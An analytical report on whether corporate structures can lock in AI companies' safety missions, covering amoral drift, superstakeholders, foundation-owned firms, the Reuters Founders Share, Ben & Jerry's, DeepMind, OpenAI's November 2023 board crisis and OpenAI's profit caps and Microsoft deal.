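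Tallarita still sees some use in better boards. He wants directors to have "cognitive distance", meaning they see the risks differently from the people who build the technology. The board that dismissed Altman may have had too little of it, since several members were AI experts, and he has the same worry about the business figures who replaced them. He also suggests outside scrutiny of directors' decisions. He thinks the best hope for private governance is to find ways to make safety profitable. He returned to the subject in November 2026 in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), a Lawfare podcast about Anthropic's listing documents. The discussion covered what could make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit.

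### Amoral drift

Tallarita took the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who introduced it in 2017. It describes how listed companies tend to drop social commitments over time, even when many shareholders support those commitments.

Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 while it pays for an expensive safeguard. A bidder who plans to scrap the safeguard offers $110. One shareholder would give up the extra $10 to keep the safeguard if the choice were hers alone. But there are millions of other shares, so refusing would almost certainly leave her with less money and not save the safeguard. She doesn't feel responsible for the outcome, so she sells. If most shareholders reason this way, the bidder wins a company whose owners would have preferred to keep the safeguard. Directors who want to keep their seats expect this, so they scrap the safeguard before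 any bidder appears. Hart and Zingales think a company can drift this way without a bidder too, because many directors believe they have a duty to maximise the value of the shares.

The suggested defences are protective terms in the certificate of incorporation, shares with unequal votes, and boards like those of charitable foundations. All three take power away from ordinary shareholders, and OpenAI and Anthropic have between them used all three. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that ordinary shareholders were the wrong people for the two companies to defend themselves against.

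### People and suppliers who can leave

The chapter's main idea is the "superstakeholder", somebody who supplies a company with something it can't do without and also owns a large stake in its future profits. An unhappy superstakeholder can stop the company's work rather than just sell their shares, as an ordinary shareholder might. At an AI company the obvious candidates are researchers with scarce skills and the technology companies that provide computing power. Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers.

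Equity gives these people a reason to take more risk. Without it, an employee on a fixed salary has reason to prefer a stable company to a reckless one, because she shares in the losses (through layoffs) but not in the gains. A supplier waiting to be paid has a similar interest in caution. The gains from equity can be large, as when OpenAI's staff sold some of their shares to an investor in February 2024 at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Start-ups seldom have enough cash to compete for scarce skills without offering shares, so founders can't easily avoid creating superstakeholders.

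On this account, a board can keep all the formal power the founders gave it and still lose real power to others. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it reversed its decision when employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. According to the chapter, a public benefit corporation would probably not have fared better, since its directors would have faced the same threat. Having a nonprofit in charge probably made things worse, because its board was too removed from the staff and from Microsoft to know how they would react.

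The chapter describes its account of OpenAI as speculative, and one episode can't show that every lock will fail in the same way. Threats to leave are also weak if staff have no other employer that can use them, or if a supplier is unwilling to lose the customer. The company may have alternatives too. A developer with contracts at three cloud providers is harder to paralyse than one with a single provider, even if their certificates of incorporation are identical.

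One way the chapter considers to weaken these pressures is to give employees more shares if the company meets safety goals over three years, and fewer if it has accidents. But someone would have to measure safety, and a board already drifting from the safety mission might choose easy targets. The chapter suggests that a body like Anthropic's Trust would be a more reliable judge. Three years is also too short for some risks, since a researcher could collect her shares long before anyone discovered that her work was dangerous.

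A company could also raise money through unusual kinds of debt and use it to pay staff and suppliers in cash. Legal scholars have proposed bonds that a company need not repay if it meets its social goals, and cheap loans that turn into shares if its founders abandon the mission. Under both, the existing owners would lose money if the company drifted from its mission. But lenders would have to accept a poor return for the sake of the mission, and it seems unlikely that enough of them would do so to fund frontier AI.

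### What Anthropic's listing changes

The chapter, published in early 2025 when OpenAI and Anthropic were both private, called the threat from traditional shareholders "virtually nonexistent". Anthropic has since gained many such shareholders. In *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), the Los Angeles Times expects them to press for profit and notes that the few other listed public benefit corporations are much smaller.

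A hostile bid of the kind Hart and Zingales describe would still be difficult. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic can't dilute the founders' 50.1% of the votes by issuing more shares. A bidder could buy every share on the market and still be outvoted on most matters. Whether a bid succeeds therefore depends more on the founders' resolve than on the public's. The founders also have money at stake. Each of the seven owns about 240 million ordinary shares, though each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

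The superstakeholders are harder to deal with. Amazon and Google still have almost no votes, because they hold Class N shares, but this does not limit any influence they have from selling computing power to Anthropic. Employees can also now sell their shares on the open market, which could make them either more or less willing to accept a pause in development. Those who have sold have less to lose from a pause, while those who still hold shares will see its cost in the share price within minutes.

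### Foundations that own companies

The best evidence against the sceptics comes from Denmark, where founders have often left control of their companies to a foundation. The foundation has no owners, and its charter sets out its purpose. It usually holds a class of shares with extra votes, so the company can sell other shares to the public while the foundation keeps control.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk through a holding company that has about 28% of the capital and 77% of the votes. The foundation's purposes under its charter are to provide a stable basis for the companies it controls and to support scientific and humanitarian causes. It used its voting power in 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in obesity drugs and its shares had fallen by more than half from their 2024 peak. The foundation wanted to replace much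 of the board, while the board wanted a more gradual change. In October the chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors announced that they would leave. In November shareholders elected Lars Rebien Sørensen, who already chaired the foundation, to chair the company too.

A mission-bound owner can therefore remove a board at one of Europe's largest companies, and neither investors nor staff could stop it. This is strong evidence against the view that formal power is always empty. But the foundation was trying to make the company more competitive and wasn't asking investors or employees to give up profit, so people with scarce skills had little reason to threaten to leave. The episode is good evidence that a foundation can control a company, but it provides little evidence about whether a foundation could make that company give up a very profitable product.

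The brewer J. C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to support science and left it his brewery. It now holds roughly 30% of the company's capital and about three-quarters of the votes. Its charter used to require it to own at least 51% of the capital, which limited how many shares the company could sell. In 2007 the foundation changed the charter to allow a much smaller stake, provided it still had a majority of the votes. Carlsberg then raised money from shareholders to help pay for its part of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle. The foundation relaxed an entrenched limit because the company needed capital, but it gave up only the 51% ownership requirement and kept control.

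Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and his colleagues have found that Danish foundation-owned companies tend to survive longer than others, borrow less and replace their managers less often. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research, mainly by Thomsen and Henry Hansmann, which finds that these companies also do fairly well financially. These findings are encouraging, but founders don't choose at random which companies to leave to a foundation. A company that was already stable and profitable is a better candidate than a struggling one, which would make foundation ownership look more effective than it is.

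Hansmann and Thomsen's work also suggests that a foundation is a better owner when its directors are somewhat separate from the company's managers, so that the managers' commercial aims don't take over. It also helps if the directors think of themselves as the company's owners. The Harvard Law Review chapter expresses doubt that Anthropic's trustees will develop this attitude, because they serve one-year terms and two of the original five had already left. The terms are renewable, so this need not be fatal, but such short terms still make it hard to feel like an owner. OpenAI has more trouble with separation, as many of the same people have sat on both its boards. Novo Nordisk also has less separation than before, now that one man chairs both the company and the foundation.

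### The share that guards Reuters

A trust can protect a company's principles without owning much of the company. In 1941, the newspapers that owned the news agency Reuters created a trust to protect its integrity, independence and freedom from bias. When Reuters sold shares to the public in 1984, it gave a single Founders Share to a separate company run by the trustees. They can use that share to outvote all other shareholders if someone tries to take control of Reuters or weaken its principles. Reuters also barred any one shareholder from owning 15% or more.

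The most important test came when the Canadian company Thomson offered to buy Reuters in 2007. Woodbridge, the Thomson family's investment company, controlled Thomson and would own just over half of the combined business. The trustees could have refused, but they agreed to make an exception to the 15% limit. In return, Woodbridge promised to support the principles, which would apply to the whole of the new company, Thomson Reuters. The Founders Share still exists.

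Defenders of locks can reasonably count this as a success, since a buyer worth billions had to negotiate with trustees who owned almost nothing. A sceptic would answer that the trustees gave up their most concrete protection the first time a serious buyer asked. Both descriptions are fair. The trustees used the bargaining power the Founders Share gave them to get a promise from the buyer.

Reuters has also had unusual financial support. When Thomson Reuters sold most of its financial data business in 2018, the buyer agreed to pay the news agency at least $325 million a year for 30 years. Journalists with guaranteed funding have less reason to please anyone. Respecting the Founders Share also costs the company relatively little, because customers pay for news they believe to be impartial. If a safety trustee delays a model for six months, the AI company can't count on customers to make up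 the lost revenue.

### Ben & Jerry's

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's is a better test, because its guardians did ask the owner to give up sales. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, the two sides agreed that an independent board, which mostly chose its own members, would look after the social mission and the integrity of the brand. Unilever would control finance and operations and make the final decision on who ran the company.

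In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Several American states responded by selling their investments in Unilever. A year later Unilever sold the brand's Israeli business to the local licensee, who went on selling the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank. Ben & Jerry's independent board sued to stop the sale, but a federal judge refused to block it, and the two sides settled in December 2022.

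Fried and Reiter draw their warning about overactive guardians partly from this dispute. Ben & Jerry's had some control over how its licensee used the name in the territories before the dispute, and none afterwards. The sceptics can also point out that the board had a real right to protect the mission, but Unilever got round it without having to amend anything, by using a power the agreement had given it.

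The board sued Unilever again in November 2024, accusing it of silencing the board's statements about Gaza. The following March, the board alleged that Unilever had removed the chief executive, David Stever, because of the company's activism. Jerry Greenfield, one of the founders, resigned in September 2025 and said that the promised independence was gone. Unilever then moved the brand into a separate listed business, the Magnum Ice Cream Company. In December 2025 Magnum introduced new rules for the board, which had chosen its own members for 25 years. One rule limited directors to nine years' service, which made the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and other long-serving directors ineligible to stay.

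The division of powers at Ben & Jerry's is what matters for AI companies. Its board had authority over the mission but not over assets, budgets or the chief executive. Anthropic's trustees are better placed in one respect, because they elect directors who share authority over all of these. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee looks more like the Ben & Jerry's board. It can stop a release, but management decides how to spend the money and whom to hire.

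### DeepMind

DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, tried to lock in its safety mission after selling itself to Google in 2014. The founders secured a promise that an ethics board would oversee their technology, then spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give them more independence. According to Parmy Olson's May 2021 report in The Wall Street Journal, one idea was a structure that nonprofit groups use, because the founders thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that spring. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, and put DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in charge of the combined group.

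The DeepMind case tests the idea that scarce staff can get their way. It doesn't show a lock failing, because Google held all the formal power. DeepMind had some of the most sought-after researchers in the world, and their leaders wanted independence but didn't get it. They also needed someone to fund their work. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and that year Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. If the founders had left, they would have needed another backer with similar resources and would have left their technology behind.

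This suggests that employees are most powerful when someone with money wants the same thing. OpenAI's staff and Microsoft both wanted Altman back, whereas DeepMind's senior staff wanted independence and the owner didn't. If this is right, safety-minded researchers may be unable to enforce a mission when the trustees won't. They could threaten to leave over a reckless release, but there may be no rich company that wants to help them carry out the threat.

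Timing also mattered at DeepMind, whose founders had the most bargaining power before they sold, when Google still needed their agreement. Anthropic avoided this mistake in timing by writing its trustees into the terms of its first large funding round, before Amazon and Google invested.

### What AI companies lack

Much of the difference between the Danish companies and the AI developers is in how they are funded. A mature drug maker or brewer pays for most of what it does out of its own sales and has enough left to pay dividends to its foundation, while a frontier AI developer still gets much of its money from investors. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed and another $26 billion in a private sale of shares. Carlsberg's foundation had to loosen its charter to pay for one acquisition,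 and in one week Anthropic raised far more than that acquisition cost.

Anthropic's share structure solves the problem that Carlsberg had. Neither the Trust's votes nor the founders' shrink when the company issues new shares, so Anthropic can keep issuing them without giving up formal control. But it still needs investors to buy them. If investors thought that the trustees were about to stop development for a year, they might refuse to pay for the next round of data centres, and Anthropic would have to choose between the pause and its place among the leading developers. A company that could cover its costs from revenue would be in a stronger position. AI revenues are growing very quickly, so this dependence on investors might fade, but only if spending on computing power grows more slowly than revenue.

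The guardians of older companies could usually serve their mission by running a successful business. Novo Nordisk's foundation wants a strong drug company, and Reuters's trustees want a trusted news agency. The guardians of an AI company face a harder case when safety and profit conflict. Ben & Jerry's got into trouble over a similar conflict that involved a small share of its sales, and the sums at an AI company would be far larger.

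Foundation ownership would also be hard to copy in the United States. American examples have been rare since the 1970s, and a 1969 tax law generally stops private foundations from holding more than a fifth of a company's voting shares. American lawyers and judges therefore have little experience with such owners, and the AI companies have had to improvise.

None of this proves that a lock must fail. The older cases suggest that guardians can keep control for a very long time when the company supports itself and they rarely ask it to give up much. These cases are much less reassuring about a company that depends on outsiders and may have to give up a great deal.

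### Public law instead

Sceptics conclude that governments should do the job. Tallarita wants "extraordinary legal controls" like those for nuclear proliferation and biological hazards, and thinks good corporate governance can help only during the transition. The Harvard Law Review chapter agrees that citizens who think AI is seriously dangerous shouldn't leave the problem to private arrangements. A law has an advantage over a company's own rules because it also applies to competitors. If every developer has to delay a dangerous model, investors can't punish one of them by moving their money to another.

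The law could also require safety structures inside companies. Fan and Nguyen, two American law professors, propose amending corporate law so that AI start-ups must have a safety committee on the board. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026 that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Applying the same terms to six companies may reduce the fear that caution will help a rival, but courts cannot enforce those terms. Legislation is also vulnerable to pressure. Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, argues that outside regulation of how companies use AI remains important and warns against letting corporations undermine it.

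## Whether a board can act against its chief executive: OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Within five days the directors had agreed to reinstate him, and most of them had given up their seats. No court, regulator or shareholder vote overruled them. The episode is therefore a fairly good test of how much power legal control over an AI company gives a board when the company's staff and main investor object.

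Much of the evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which reached trial in spring 2026. Signed documents and text messages establish the order of events fairly well, but accounts of why they happened come mostly from the testimony of people who had money, jobs or reputations at stake. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the court documents, cautions that they are a partial record, chosen to support Musk's claims.

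### The five days

Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president and board chair Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit as the "overall governing body" for all of OpenAI's activities and stated that the independent directors held no equity. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat. According to GeekWire, a 2019 agreement gave Microsoft an effective veto over mergers and changes to the company's structure, but apparently not over the choice of chief executive.

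Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, reports that D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner signed a document on 16 November that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. The directors told her that evening. She warned Microsoft the next day, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. The public statement accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with the board and gave no examples. Brockman, who had lost his place as chair, resigned within hours, and so did OpenAI's head of research and several other researchers.

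By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later confirmed that the company had estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion. That was enough to match employees' pay and their unvested equity, the shares OpenAI had promised them but they had not yet earned.

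The directors briefly considered a merger with Anthropic, in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. In an October 2025 deposition, *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever recalled a weekend call with Anthropic's leaders about the proposal. He opposed it and remembered the other directors as much more supportive. He did not know which side had approached the other, and said the talks ended quickly because Anthropic saw practical obstacles. Microsoft could probably have vetoed a merger anyway.

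On Sunday the board said it stood by its decision. It replaced Murati, who was working to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. That night Nadella announced Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key colleagues.

More than 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, according to Field. 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying Bloomberg, gives over 700 signatories among about 770 employees. On either count, more than nine in ten employees signed. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever added his, though he had signed the dismissal four days earlier. Employees also had a share sale pending, which valued OpenAI at $80 billion when it went through the following February.

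The two sides settled on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive under a board made up of D'Angelo, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. McCauley, Toner and Sutskever left the board. In return, the old directors kept Altman and Brockman from regaining their board seats and secured an investigation by the new board into what had happened. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

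Microsoft also had some influence over the new board, though seemingly more through its objections than its recommendations. When Altman's side asked Nadella about candidates, he objected to Diane Greene and Bing Gordon. According to GeekWire, he explained in court that both had ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined the board. Microsoft also suggested 13 or 14 people, but according to The American Bazaar, none of them initially got a seat.

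### What the directors knew

Sutskever had prepared a 52-page memo for the independent directors. It accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

The directors gave similar reasons under oath. Fortune (2026) quotes Toner as saying there was "no single cause", but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them. She and Toner had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. Altman replied that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but accepted that he had probably not emailed the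 directors about this release. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that he told the court there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board".

One accusation bears directly on safety. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board, and that she did not believe this was true (Dupré 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Sutskever included the incident in his memo but never checked with the lawyer concerned. He admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review. Murati's account is therefore first-hand evidence of what Altman told her, but the memo did not establish whether the model had been reviewed.

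The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers found that:

- the dismissal followed a loss of trust, and did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances
- the old board's public statement accurately recounted its decision and its reasons
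- the directors acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond to their concerns
- they had not expected to destabilise the company
- dismissing Altman was within their "broad discretion", but his conduct "did not mandate removal"

Supporters of either side can cite the last of these findings. A board may replace a chief executive even if no misconduct compels it to. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify as an expert, told the jury that a nonprofit board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. The dismissal was therefore probably lawful, even if it was unwise.

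The finding on product safety is also narrower than it sounds, because a dispute about honesty can matter a great deal to a safety mission. Directors cannot judge whether a model is safe if they cannot trust what the chief executive tells them. OpenAI published only the summary, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed the evidence. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board in the settlement that restored Altman. However, Altman's allies did not consider Summers a safe choice. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, texted that leaving Altman's future to Summers was "too risky".

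### Why a lawful decision did not last

Staff equity is the explanation that fits the Harvard Law Review chapter's idea of superstakeholders. The pending sale could have made many employees rich, and a collapsing company would have struggled to complete it. This helps explain why people who had little to do with Altman might have signed the letter. Microsoft's willingness to match their equity would also have left them with much less money to lose by carrying out the threat. However, Sutskever testified that he was not worried about his own equity that weekend. CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* reports that his stake was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, which makes his testimony weak evidence about his motives.

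If equity was the main cause, staff at other AI companies will defend the value of their shares rather than any particular leader. They might welcome the dismissal of a chief executive who was driving customers away, but they would resist a board that wanted to stop development for a year, even if the chief executive agreed with the board.

There is less evidence in the record that dependence on Microsoft's computing power played a part. Microsoft does not threaten to cut OpenAI off in any of the published messages, and Nadella said on 19 November that it remained committed to the partnership (*A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, 2023). Microsoft's computers probably mattered more because departing researchers could use them to continue their work. Microsoft also had a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. Nadella told the jury that Microsoft would still have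 had a position in AI if OpenAI had imploded (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*).

This suggests that using several cloud providers would give another company only limited protection, because any one of them could still offer jobs to the company's staff. A supplier that develops its own models is the greater danger, because it can put a rival's researchers to work immediately.

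The evidence for poor preparation is stronger, and some of it comes from people who supported the dismissal. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Murati had less than a day's notice that she would be running the company. According to Toner, Murati said she would stay on as interim chief executive only if the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner complained that Murati would not tell her own team how much her concerns had contributed to the dismissal, and was waiting to see which way the wind would blow when "she was the wind". Toner had an interest in blaming somebody else, but the documents do support the view that Murati's position mattered. The board was in serious trouble once its chosen successor led the campaign to reverse its decision.

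Better preparation might not have enabled a board with the same legal powers to remove Altman. OpenAI's directors kept their plan secret because they feared that he would stop them, and secrecy made it hard to gather evidence or win over staff beforehand. Preparing more openly might have ended the attempt sooner. The opportunity to remove him could also easily have been lost. Sutskever had wanted Altman to go for at least a year, but thought it impossible until several directors left and most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. Sutskever and Altman had also discussed removing Toner from the board after she published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. If an ally of Altman had taken her seat, the vote might have been three against three.

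The case for dismissal may have been too weak. Much of the memo was second-hand. It listed people the directors might want to interview, but Sutskever did not know whether anybody had spoken to them, and he had not checked the claims himself because "it didn't occur" to him. If so, another board would do much better if it could prove something specific and serious, such as a chief executive hiding the results of a safety test. Any company, including Microsoft, would have been embarrassed to hire someone who had done that.

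But hardly any of the people who signed the letter had seen the memo, so its contents cannot have directly caused the revolt. They were reacting to a decision that nobody had properly explained, and even a strong case might have looked weak to them. The later testimony gives a little evidence on whether a fuller explanation would have helped. The accusations against Altman became public in detail in 2025 and 2026, and he is still chief executive. But by then he had a different board and had been back for years, so the comparison with that first weekend is poor.

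These explanations are mostly compatible. The board's silence left staff with no reason to accept the dismissal, their equity gave them a reason to oppose it, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Microsoft's offer seems the most necessary of the three. Without other jobs to go to, angry employees could have protested for weeks while Shear settled in. But Murati testified that Google DeepMind and Musk's AI companies were also trying to recruit OpenAI's staff, as Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’* reports. If Microsoft had not intervened, the researchers might have left for several different companies, and the board would have kept control of a much weaker OpenAI.

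### What a board would need

The directors had enough legal power to dismiss Altman but lacked practical means, some of which a company could write into its governing documents.

A board needs lawyers and staff who answer only to it. OpenAI's directors had some outside advisers but relied on one executive to collect screenshots from another. An investigator working for the board could have interviewed the people the memo named and found out whether GPT-4 Turbo went through its safety review. Those interviews might have alerted Altman, so the board would also need the power to protect witnesses and stop managers from interfering.

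A board also needs information that does not pass through the chief executive. McCauley told the court that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed. This is a poor arrangement when the board may have to judge those leaders. Directors could have the right to see safety results and question senior staff alone. In March 2024 the new board created an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers, which helps but depends on someone choosing to call.

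A successor has to agree in advance, know the reasons for the dismissal and be willing to defend them. Murati knew many of the reasons, since she had supplied the evidence, but she did not want to defend the dismissal. Shear had not supplied the evidence and had no time to win the staff's confidence. To find a better candidate, a board has to tell at least one more person about the plan, and that person may tell the chief executive.

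The board needs a public explanation ready on the first day, specific enough for employees and investors to judge, so witnesses have to accept that they will probably be identified. OpenAI's directors seem to have had a serious accusation but no witness willing to make it publicly. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers even in private, and he suspected "jealousies". The board gave him little reason not to back Altman, though he might have done so anyway.

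Control over assets is the hardest of these to arrange. The nonprofit controlled the legal entity, but Microsoft owned the computers and had a licence to the technology, and the researchers could resign, which no contract can prevent. A board would be in a better position if partners lost their licences when they hired large numbers of the company's staff, or if the company owned more of its data centres. Investors would demand a lot in return for the first, and would have to provide most of the large sum needed for the second.

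### The case for the reversal

Many of the people involved think the system worked because those who understood the company best corrected an inexperienced board's serious mistake before it did permanent damage. Murati is the most persuasive witness for this view because she had little reason to flatter Altman. She testified that he created "chaos" by telling people different things, but she still wanted him back. In June 2026 she said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart without him.

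Sutskever's evidence supports the same conclusion. He recalled executives telling the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. Her answer has a basis in the nonprofit's duty, which was to humanity and not to the survival of a company. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he was sure that the board was not facing them.

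There is also a good argument that reinstating Altman served the mission. If the board had refused, most of OpenAI's researchers would apparently have gone to Microsoft, where they could have built the same models on the same computers without a nonprofit overseeing them. Directors who cared only about safety could reasonably have preferred a company under Altman and a new board to one under Shear that had lost most of its researchers. The board also obtained an investigation that Altman had not previously faced.

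This argument would justify giving way to almost anyone who could take the work elsewhere, however good the board's reasons were. It would apply even to a chief executive who had hidden a dangerous test result, if enough of the staff would follow him. A board that always accepts the argument has no real power over its chief executive, but never accepting it may leave nobody to carry out the mission the board is protecting.

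The five days did little to settle the separate question of whether the directors were right about Altman. The employees who threatened to leave had not seen the evidence, and Microsoft offered them jobs without getting a clear account of it. WilmerHale began its review on 8 December, more than two weeks after OpenAI announced Altman's return.

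## Whether limits on profit survive the need for capital

OpenAI's staff and Microsoft both stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed in November 2023, even though OpenAI had capped what each of them could earn. OpenAI introduced the cap in March 2019 with OpenAI LP, a partnership it set up that year as its for-profit subsidiary.

### How the capped partnership paid out

Investors and employees joined as limited partners, who share in a partnership's profits but do not run it. OpenAI agreed on a maximum return with each partner in advance, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors, the maximum was 100 times their investment, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion, as TechCrunch pointed out at the time.

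OpenAI justified such a high cap on returns by the risk these investors were taking, and expected to offer lower caps as it made progress. It also expected to create far more value than it would owe its partners, which would leave the nonprofit with the largest share. Only directors with no stake in the partnership could vote on payouts.

OpenAI's profit caps fell at first. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits". Microsoft was not in the first round and negotiated its own terms. It had committed about $13 billion by early 2023, and a memo to its board that January put its target return at $92 billion, or about seven times its investment.

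The technology writer M.G. Siegler writes that Microsoft was also to be paid early, receiving 75% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its investment and 49% after that. David Schizer, Musk's expert witness, explained at the 2026 trial that the nonprofit had a capped claim too. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that the 2023 agreement valued the nonprofit's intellectual property at $60.8 million and capped the return on it at $6.08 billion, again 100 times. The capped claims totaled $275 billion, and the nonprofit would collect the remainder only after OpenAI had paid them all.

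Schizer asked whether Microsoft's contribution was really 15 times as important as the nonprofit's. His comparison leaves out the remainder, which was the nonprofit's main claim. His stronger objection was that investors' ceilings would rise by 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid them, and every increase would come out of the remainder. At that rate a ceiling doubles in about four years. In 2023 the press reported the annual increase without confirmation from OpenAI, and Microsoft's memo later confirmed it for Microsoft's own claim. Nadella defended the terms by saying that the return could just as easily have been zero.

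### The clause that ended Microsoft's rights at AGI

OpenAI also limited which technology its largest investor could use. Under the 2019 deal, Microsoft became its preferred partner for selling technology short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology, and would refuse any licence contrary to the mission. Microsoft would not get access to AGI if OpenAI built it. Not for Private Gain valued this exclusion because it left OpenAI free not to commercialise AGI at all.

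The clause could have cut off Microsoft's access to the technology just when it became most valuable, and Microsoft wanted the clause removed. Accounts differ on when it began to weaken. Musk's lawyer told the jury that a 2023 update had extended Microsoft's access to AGI, whereas Not for Private Gain dates the loss of the AGI exclusion to the October 2025 restructuring. That month's agreement kept Microsoft's exclusive rights until AGI, and Microsoft (2025) stated that its share of OpenAI's revenue would last until an expert panel verified that AGI had arrived. OpenAI could therefore no longer end the payments just by announcing that it had built AGI.

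Six months later the two companies dropped the clause. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through other cloud providers, including Amazon, with which it had a $50 billion arrangement. Microsoft exchanged its exclusive licence for a non-exclusive one that runs through 2032 however far the technology advances. Microsoft (2026) says it will receive a share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times that "we gave up exclusivity in return for certainty" (*OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*, The Irish Times, 2026).

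The new agreement also has a cap, which limits the total revenue OpenAI will share with Microsoft. Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue sharing at $38 billion* (2026) repeats the $38 billion figure from The Information, which Reuters had not verified. Unlike the 2019 cap, this one leaves any money above the limit in the company, where it benefits all shareholders, and the nonprofit gets only its portion.

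### From ceilings to ordinary shares

In October 2025, after long negotiations with two attorneys general, OpenAI replaced the capped claims with a single kind of ordinary stock that has no ceiling on its value. The OpenAI Foundation received 26%, then worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft about 27%. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

OpenAI had argued that profit caps no longer suited a crowded field, but it also needed money. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* notes that investors in OpenAI's last two funding rounds could reportedly reclaim tens of billions of dollars if the company did not shed its nonprofit controls in time. The board's chair, Bret Taylor, focused more on the benefit to the charity, writing in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources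 before AGI arrives". Under the old terms, it might have waited decades for its remainder or never received one.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, replies that the nonprofit already held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion, and gave them up for a much smaller share. The group Not for Private Gain, more cautiously, doubts that the new stake matches the expected value of the old one, though it would be pleased if it did. It points out that outsiders cannot check because OpenAI has not disclosed its final profit caps. By September 2026 the group counted the stake, then worth close to $200 billion, as a real benefit of the restructuring, but still regarded the deal as a major loss for the public.

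Much of this wealth is held in shares. The Foundation has committed $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI, but it has to turn shares into cash before it can spend that much. The Chronicle of Philanthropy quotes the head of another foundation, who called an early round of $40.5 million in grants "an embarrassingly small amount".

### What the nonprofit gave up

Let C be the total of all capped claims and V the total that the company ever pays out. Under the cap, the nonprofit receives only its own small claim until V exceeds C, and then it receives V − C. With a 26% stake, it receives 0.26V. The two amounts are equal when V − C = 0.26V, or V = C/0.74, and above that point the nonprofit receives more under the cap.

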